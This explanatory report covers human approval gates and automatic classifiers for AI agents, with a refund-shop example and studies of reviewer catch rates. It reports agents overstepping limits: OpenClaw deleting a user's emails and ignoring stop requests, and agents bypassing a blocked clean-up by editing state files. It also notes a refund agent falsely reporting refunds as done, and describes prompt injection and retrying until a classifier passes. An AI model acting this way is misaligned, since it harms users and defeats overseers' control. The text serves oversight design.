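One task may need more than one approval. If an agent is writing to everyone who bought a faulty toaster, a person might approve the plan first, and later the finished text and list of recipients. The agent can look up the orders in between without permission. Anthropic's products let users choose, for each kind of action, whether Claude may always do it, must ask first, or may not do it. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

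Holding a whole batch of refunds until release lets the reviewer compare payments with each other. Two payments for one order are obvious in a list sorted by order number. But when review waits until the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, about 45% of 30-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98³⁰), and the reviewer may have to start again.

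In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model for spacing the checks in such tasks. They watched eight people supervise agents. When something had gone wrong, the participants typically confirmed the error, went through the steps to locate it, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The model builds on this pattern and weighs the time each check takes against the time a late discovery would waste. In a trial with 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

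This model minimises time rather than harm, so it is useful for deciding how often to check long, reversible work, such as a spreadsheet. If the agent has to make an irreversible payment at step 12, a person should approve it first, even if the model would put the next check at step 15.

### How soon deployed agents stop for a person

Most organisations that had agents in use in 2025 let them take only a few steps before a person had to intervene. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 deployed agents for which this question was answered, 68% took fewer than ten steps before intervention and 47% took fewer than five. The paper's summary gives the limit for the 68% as "at most 10". Research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

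The teams limited the number of steps partly because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Agents that served outside customers had especially tight restrictions, with mandatory approval at critical steps. Some teams removed the need for approval. For example, one agent that investigated faults in live systems could write reports for engineers but could not change anything.

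The delay from an approval gate may matter less than expected. Pan and colleagues had response-time data for 53 deployed agents, 66% of which could take minutes or longer to respond. Many of these worked in the background on tasks that would have taken a person even longer.

The step counts don't show how carefully people checked the agent's work when it stopped, or whether the fifth step was riskier than the fourth. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and events. The data ended in November 2025, and teams may well allow longer runs now that models are more capable. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

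### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted many of Summer Yue's emails although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, which can run commands on its user's computer.

Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced Yue's account. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new text. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

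Yue's screenshot shows four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it to stop, but the agent kept running commands. Yue ran to the computer. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she could stop it only by killing all processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports, in a summary marked as AI-generated, that hundreds of emails were lost. The screenshot supports the order of events, but the explanation that compaction removed the instruction is Yue's own.

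OpenClaw had a stronger safeguard at the time. The January 20 version of its *Exec approvals* (2026) describes a check that lets a command run on the user's computer only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where required, the user approves it. Yue doesn't mention in her posts how she had configured this check. Even when it is active, a user who permits a program so that the agent can search mail also permits deletions if the same program does both. OpenClaw's current version lets users restrict a permitted program to particular arguments.

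### What a gate needs in order to hold

Yue's instruction was part of the text the agent read, so it could disappear with that text. A sentence in the refund agent's instructions that forbids payments above $500 has the same weakness. The shop should enforce the limit in the payment service, which can refuse any larger refund that has no approval record. The agent must not have credentials to create such a record or permission to change the gate's settings.

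The payment service also has to check every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the stored permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

An approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, when a command goes to another machine for approval, the software stores the command, the folder it will run in and the session it belongs to. If any of these change after the request, the software rejects the run as a mismatch. It also refuses to run an approved script if the file has since changed. If the software can't work out which single file a command will run, it denies the command because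 it can't guarantee this protection.

Approval for a refund should specify the order, the amount and the receiving card, and it should work only once. The payment service should check the order again just before paying, because a colleague may have refunded the customer by hand since the approval, making the approved refund a duplicate.

If nobody answers an approval request, the action has to stay blocked. By default, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval when it can't reach an approval screen, but users can change this setting to allow everything. Anthropic's automatic reviewer hands over to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run instead. At the refund shop, this rule means that a customer who asks for a $900 refund at two in the morning has to wait until staff arrive. The agent should tell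 the customer that the request is awaiting approval instead of making another false report of a completed refund.

The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For the $900 refund, this means the order, the payment history, the customer's messages and the relevant part of the policy, taken directly from the shop's systems. A summary by the agent may repeat the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch. If the agent misread the delivery date, its summary will probably contain the wrong date and a sound argument based on it. Putting the evidence on one screen also keeps the review at three minutes. As the table of thresholds shows, a nine-minute review is worth its cost only for refunds above $1,500.

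### The dispute over approving every action

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve everything an agent does, because it thinks they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary, partly because it found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees with Anthropic. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, published by the programming-tool company Cursor, add that people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully.

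The figures for the refund shop support Anthropic and Cursor's conclusion, although both companies sell agents that are more attractive when they interrupt less. Having a person review every refund would cost far more than it saved, and requiring approval for every tool call would be worse. If the agent needed ten calls per request, reviewers would face 100,000 approvals a day, mostly for lookups.

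The evidence from experienced users is weaker. It shows how they prefer to work, but not that this prevents more harm. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of it comes from programming, where people can test the result before they release it. A refund can't be tested before the money is sent. The option to intervene also didn't help Yue much, since she noticed the problem within minutes but couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

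Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk grows with autonomy. Their position still allows agents that do routine work alone and stop before serious actions. The six agencies require approval only for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse.

The remaining disagreement is whether a regulator should require a person's approval for particular kinds of action. Anthropic's objection is strong against requiring approval for every file edit or order lookup, but much weaker for actions such as deleting a company's customer database, which are rare enough for someone to examine each request. Anthropic itself writes that its automatic reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

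Having a person review every action can still make sense on a small scale. A shop with 20 refund requests a day could review them all in an hour for $25. At the error rate and catch rate used here, the reviews would prevent only about $3 of losses a day. But they would also show the shop how its agent treats real customers, which may be worth the other $22 in the first weeks, when the shop doesn't yet know the agent's error rate.

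## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous action

An approval gate is worth having only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. The refund shop calculations were based on the assumption that reviewers catch half of the errors. In a controlled test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught about one dangerous command in seven.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

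Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic also reports that the automatic reviewer stopped 800 commands that the person let through, and that the person stopped six that the automatic reviewer let through. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

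| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and the automatic reviewer would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands. That is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic reviewer alone, so 1,053 human decisions would have stopped six more commands. If people's mistakes had been independent of the automatic reviewer's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the automatic reviewer misjudged were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

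A person who can overrule the automatic reviewer could lower the catch rate. If the testers had decided the 937 blocked commands in the same way, they would have released 800 of them, and the combined catch rate would have dropped to 13%. Someone who sees a warning first would presumably look more carefully than the testers did. Still, a shop that lets clerks release blocked payments should check how often they release ones that should have stayed blocked.

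### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the plausible range around 13.6% due to chance is only about 12% to 16%. There is more uncertainty about whether the testers resemble people who supervise agents at work.

The participants had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer whose own files are at stake may read a prompt more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the bias could run either way. The participants' skills are also unclear, which matters because a person who can't read a shell command is unlikely to see that it is dangerous. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

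Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so 13.6% is the share of testers who caught it. This could mean that about one tester in seven was reliably careful, or that every tester would have noticed about one dangerous command in seven. The difference matters to a deployer, which could choose careful reviewers in the first case but not in the second. The decline from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous. Fatigue would explain it, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor decided when the dangerous command would appear, or how many harmless commands the testers refused.

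Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automatic reviewer the default. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people for constant approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these doubts are unlikely to change which figure is higher. The test is good evidence that frequent prompts about technical commands are a poor safeguard, but much weaker evidence about a clerk who decides 25 refunds a day with the order history on the screen.

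### Why an approval rate cannot show whether review works

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate depends on both the reviewer's skill and the quality of the requests, so this figure is not a miss rate. Suppose reviewers at the refund shop decide 1,000 requests, of which five are wrong. They would approve 99.5% if they caught all five and approved the rest, and 100% if they approved everything.

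| Reviewer | Wrong refunds refused | Valid refunds refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 0.15 on average | 29.85 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Finds every error but is too strict | 5 | 25 | 97% | 100% |

The approval rates of a reviewer who never looks at the actions and one who never makes a mistake differ by half a percentage point. The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous action and the other is useless.

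In symbols, let *p* be the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the share of valid requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

1 − *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

A shop that knows only this total can't calculate *d*, but it can learn something about it if it also knows that errors are common. If one request in ten were wrong, a 97% approval rate would mean that at least 70% of the errors got through, because there would be only three refusals for every ten errors. When errors are rare, the approval rate is compatible with any catch rate.

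The same objection applies to the 39% of plans that users reject. A user may turn down a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, and refusing has little downside at that stage. Users refuse only 3% of single actions, which is consistent with people reading plans more closely but doesn't show that they find the mistakes in those plans.

The 97% figure also excludes every action that users have exempted from review. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with all permission prompts bypassed. A deployer that adds prompts may therefore end up with less review than before if its staff can switch them off.

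### What experienced users do instead

Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic looked for evidence in complete Claude Code sessions and in 998,481 separate tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API.

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that growing user trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

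Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also became more common over the same range of experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9%.

The two trends are consistent with each other because they reflect different ways of supervising. A user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because refusing the next prompt has the same effect. Once the user has turned the prompts off, interrupting is the only way left to object. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and 91% of their turns run without interruption.

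Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings steered beginners towards approving each step. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

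Why users interrupt matters more for safety than how often they do. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. An interruption rate is therefore no better than an approval rate as a measure of how many dangerous actions people catch.

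Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of these stops, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

People took some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't.

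### Why people miss what they rarely see

Psychologists studied this problem in airport screening and radiology long before people supervised AI agents. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become very inaccurate when the target they are looking for seldom appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where a target appeared in at most one search in ten. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

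Mitroff and Biggs report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that the cancer rate in mammography is about 0.5%, the same as the refund agent's error rate. They found, using data from millions of searches, that exceedingly rare kinds of item are especially easy to miss. At the shop, a payment to a stranger's account would be much rarer than an ordinary undeserved refund, so a tired clerk is a poor defence against the most serious failure on the list. Restricting the refund tool to the original card would prevent such payments without relying on anyone's attention.

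Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing start to answer sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that misses drop when people can correct a hasty answer. Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the misses at low frequency mainly to mind wandering. Both haste and inattention could contribute to the decline in Anthropic's test, but they call for different remedies. Letting reviewers take back an approval would help those who answer hastily, but inattentive reviewers wouldn't use the option.

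People also tend to trust a system that has worked well. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) covers older research on automation, in which reliable machines led operators to monitor less and to accept recommendations without looking for their own evidence. It also discusses what Bainbridge (1983) called the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people who supervise it lose the practice they need to step in. A clerk who only approves the agent's refunds may slowly forget how to decide one. The shop can counter this by having the same clerks decide some of the random sample from scratch.

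In the search experiments, people look at pictures and decide in seconds, while a refund reviewer reads documents and takes minutes. The effect probably runs in the same direction for refund reviews, but the exact miss rates don't carry over.

### Experiments on people supervising agents

Two experiments from 2026 resemble the shop's situation more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds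 of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in two. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

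| Experiment | What people judged | Share of cases with a problem | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during programming | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, decision on every action | Plain-language descriptions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, approval where a model asked | The same descriptions | 7 of 10 prompts | 53.9% |
| Yan, rules written in advance | The same descriptions | 7 of 18 | 39.6% |
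| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that had passed its checks | 2 of 4 tasks | 39.4% |

These percentages measure different things, since a refusal in Yan's experiment partly reflects personal preference. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. But 35% also allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. As in Anthropic's test, the participants had nothing real at stake.

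Rarity can't explain these misses, because problems were common in both experiments. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 65 of 71 cases with a hidden error, people did more than run the compulsory check, but they examined something the task's requirements put at risk in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the error, and in 30 they recognised the error. They fixed 28 errors, two of them through direct editing outside this sequence.

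In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. People needed an idea of what might be wrong before they could choose a useful test. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

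People's confidence did not help identify the errors they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where an error remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Yan's participants also felt in control under all three arrangements, regardless of what they failed to catch. A deployer therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether the process works.

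Writing rules in advance did not help people block more excessive actions in Yan's experiment. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. After adjustment, the rule-writing group's blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. The difference from the group with the model was less certain. An organization that writes "ask a person" into its policy only postpones the decision, so it should use "never" for actions it already knows it would refuse.

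Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after seeing their results from the first three tasks, fixing 51% of the hidden errors in the next three, up from 28%. More of their checks targeted a real risk, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may come from practice or from suspecting a trap. The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is weak.

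### Designing the reviewer's decision

The shop holds 100 large refunds a day for review. One clerk reviewing them all would make half of the decisions after the fiftieth, when Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous actions. Four clerks reviewing 25 each would take the same five hours in total. If the clerks' catch rate fell as the testers' did, splitting the work would matter a great deal, because under the break-even rule a drop from 17% to 5% raises the smallest refund worth reviewing from about $1,470 to $5,000.

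Fewer prompts also allow each decision to cover more. Approving one mailing to 300 customers, with the text and the list side by side, takes more thought than approving 300 identical emails, but the reviewer does it only once. However, a single approval can cover too many actions. A clerk who releases 200 refunds with one click has probably read none of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the risk they see, their trust in it, their time and their fatigue. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

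The screen should first show what will happen if the clerk approves. "Pay $900 for an order the carrier shows as undelivered" is easier to judge than the name of a tool and a row of codes. Yan's experiment can't show how much such wording helps, because all participants saw plain descriptions with the amount, recipient or data involved. They still approved many actions they had not requested. The clerk also needs to know what nobody has checked. If software has confirmed the order number and the card but not the reason for the refund, a green tick beside the request will mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces state what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested.

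Reviewers need time to read, but a compulsory wait is a poor way to provide it. People who fixed a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though part of the difference is the time it takes to make the fix. In visual search, forcing people to wait before answering did not remove their tendency to miss rare targets. The shop would do better to drop any hourly quota and look at how long decisions take. If a review needs three minutes and a clerk decides in ten seconds, the clerk can't have read the evidence. A slow decision doesn't show that the clerk read it, because the clerk may have been doing something else.

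Clerks also need to be free to refuse. If a manager counts each refusal as a delay, or if clerks have to write a long justification for refusing but none for approving, they have an incentive to approve. A refusal could send the case to a colleague for a fresh decision, so that a cautious clerk doesn't have to win an argument with the agent. If clerks can withdraw an approval until the six o'clock transfer, they also have time to reconsider hasty approvals.

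### Measuring each gate with planted cases

The shop can test its clerks with planted errors, as it tests its monitors. Adding two wrong requests a day to the 100 that the clerks review would give it 60 results after 30 days, at a cost of $75 in reviewing time. If the clerks refused 30 of the 60 planted requests, the catch rate would be about 50%, with a plausible range from 38% to 62%.

The payment service must never pay a planted request, even if a clerk approves it. Planted requests should look real. If they all use invented customers with odd names, the clerks will learn to spot the names. The shop should tell its staff that it plants requests, but not which ones. It should also count the valid requests that clerks refuse, because otherwise a clerk can score 100% by refusing everything.

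The results are more informative about the approval step as a whole than about any one clerk. If each of the four clerks sees 15 planted cases in a month and one catches seven, that clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 73%, so ranking the clerks on these numbers would mostly reward luck.

Planting cases may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a known T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each extra trial, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from people's impression that Ts were more common,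 and that feedback alone was not enough to explain it.

Airport screening machines already do something similar. They add pictures of weapons to scans of passengers' bags and notify the screener afterwards that the image was artificial. The system is compulsory in many countries and is used mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

The shop may benefit less than the people in Becker and colleagues' study did. The study's extra trials raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%, while two planted cases a day would raise the shop's share of wrong requests only from 0.5% to about 2.5%. People in the study who saw mostly one kind of planted target also improved mainly at finding that kind, so a shop that plants only duplicate payments may train its clerks to look for duplicates and overlook undeserved refunds.

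The shop can decide in advance what result would make it change the gate. The refunds it holds average $800, so a review pays for itself only if clerks catch at least 31% of the errors. A result of 30 out of 60, or 50%, is well above that threshold. If the clerks caught only eight, or 13%, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the gate would cost more than it saved. The shop would then have to improve the evidence on the screen, give each clerk fewer cases or find another check for these refunds.

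## Using a second model to approve routine actions

Having a person review every $60 refund costs more than it saves, but a second model can check each action much more cheaply. The best-documented example is auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic published auto mode's design on March 25, 2026, and has since changed parts of it.

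### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto mode lets tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. Everything else goes to a classifier unless a rule set by the user already allows or forbids it. This includes running shell commands, making web requests, calling outside services, changing files elsewhere on the computer, and starting subagents, which are additional agents that take over part of a task.

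Users' own permission rules could leave the classifier with little to check. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had permitted every shell command. Another 43% had permitted whole programming languages, which is nearly as broad because a script can run almost any command. While auto mode is on, it suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one particular test.

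The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

### How the reviewer judges permission

The classifier has to judge what an action would do, because a harmless-looking command can have a dangerous effect. It should assess the contents of any script the agent writes and runs, and treat a chain of commands as one action. It first compares the action with more than 20 blocking rules, including rules against destroying data, switching off logs and skipping the review of shared code. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and finally for the user's authorisation.

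That authorisation has to be specific. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a user who wants to allow a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, must name the branch. Writing only "you can force-push" does not clear the block. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. Some blocks, such as the one on sending private code or passwords to an outside service, stay in place whatever the user writes. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

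Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for instance by saying "don't push", and the classifier will then block it. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find such instructions, and compaction can remove them. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any prohibition that must hold.

### Why it does not read the agent's explanations

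Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's text and the results of its tools. It removes the text because it might include an argument that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, which the classifier might accept, and the tool results because attackers' instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address, the classifier receives the agent's call to send the file but not the page. The user didn't mention that address, which is reason enough to block the call.

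When Anthropic tested other combinations, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier miss more overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. With the chosen combination, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Claude Code's classifier now also receives some more context, including the project's standing instructions and, before a destructive command, whether the project contains unsaved work.

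Experiments also support reviewing an action in a separate conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the action had taken place. In a test with code patches, ratings from a fresh conversation separated working from faulty patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated its own patch in the same reply, the AUROC was 0.89. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions if they reviewed it in the conversation where they had written it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The same model can therefore act as both agent and reviewer without this particular bias if it reviews in a fresh conversation. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, but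 the effect appeared in models from several companies.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one extra attempt.

The handover to the user after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, is needed because an agent that keeps trying may find a version of the action that the classifier allows. Suppose each attempt has a 17% chance of passing, the miss rate Anthropic measured in March, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, for three attempts and 98% for 20. Repeated attempts at the same action resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower, but stopping early still helps. The limit of 20 is for agents that spread forbidden attempts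 among harmless work and never reach three refusals in a row.

Random false alarms will rarely trigger either limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given harmless actions are all blocked is about 1 in 16 million, and 20 refusals would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Repeated refusals usually share a cause, which in Anthropic's experience is mostly that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

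When an unattended run reaches a limit, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the run continue instead of ending it. Deployers who leave agents unattended should therefore add their own rule to stop such a run and alert the monitoring owner.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls by its own employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

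| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40. Without it, a user would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, and auto mode would be little use for long tasks. But with the second stage, the system misses about nine of the 52 overeager actions instead of three or four. The second stage only reviews actions that the first has flagged, so it can allow a dangerous action but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

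Nine misses in 52 is a small sample. The standard error of the miss rate is

√(0.173 × 0.827 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.052

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of about 7% to 28%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from half to nearly twice the published rate.

The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. The 52 actions are ones an employee refused or someone flagged later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare options for what the classifier reads, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

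### Vague instructions taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force push. In other cases it relied on the user's approval of an earlier, similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Its August announcement doesn't include a repeat of the test on real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much the stricter rules on approval have helped.

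Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the exact target, scope or risk unclear, and assessed the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. For example, when the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

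Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and stopped 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their requests are unlike ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict the 17%, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely people write their instructions.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. This is mostly reasonable when the user is a programmer who owns the files. A refund agent's user, however, is a customer, so a shop that copied auto mode's design would have to give its reviewer the refund policy as the source of authority and have the reviewer treat the customer's messages as claims to check.

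### Harm that the command does not show

The classifier approves some dangerous actions because nothing in the text it receives looks dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`. The command runs instructions stored in a project file, which in this case also delete three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. The classifier doesn't receive the results of file reads, so it would not have had those instructions even if the agent had read them.

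Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace without internet access and records what changes. A reviewing model then reads the user's request and a short report of the changes. The changes stay if the model approves them, and the software restores the earlier state if it refuses. For the database command, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked it.

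Wu and colleagues compared the two reviewers inside Claude Code. On 682 programming tasks with a hidden risk, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool destroyed a file, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier was an OpenAI model, so the percentages don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues also developed Caper themselves and ran each task only once. But both reviewers used the same models, so the large gap on the second set is good evidence that seeing an action's effects helps a reviewer prevent harm.

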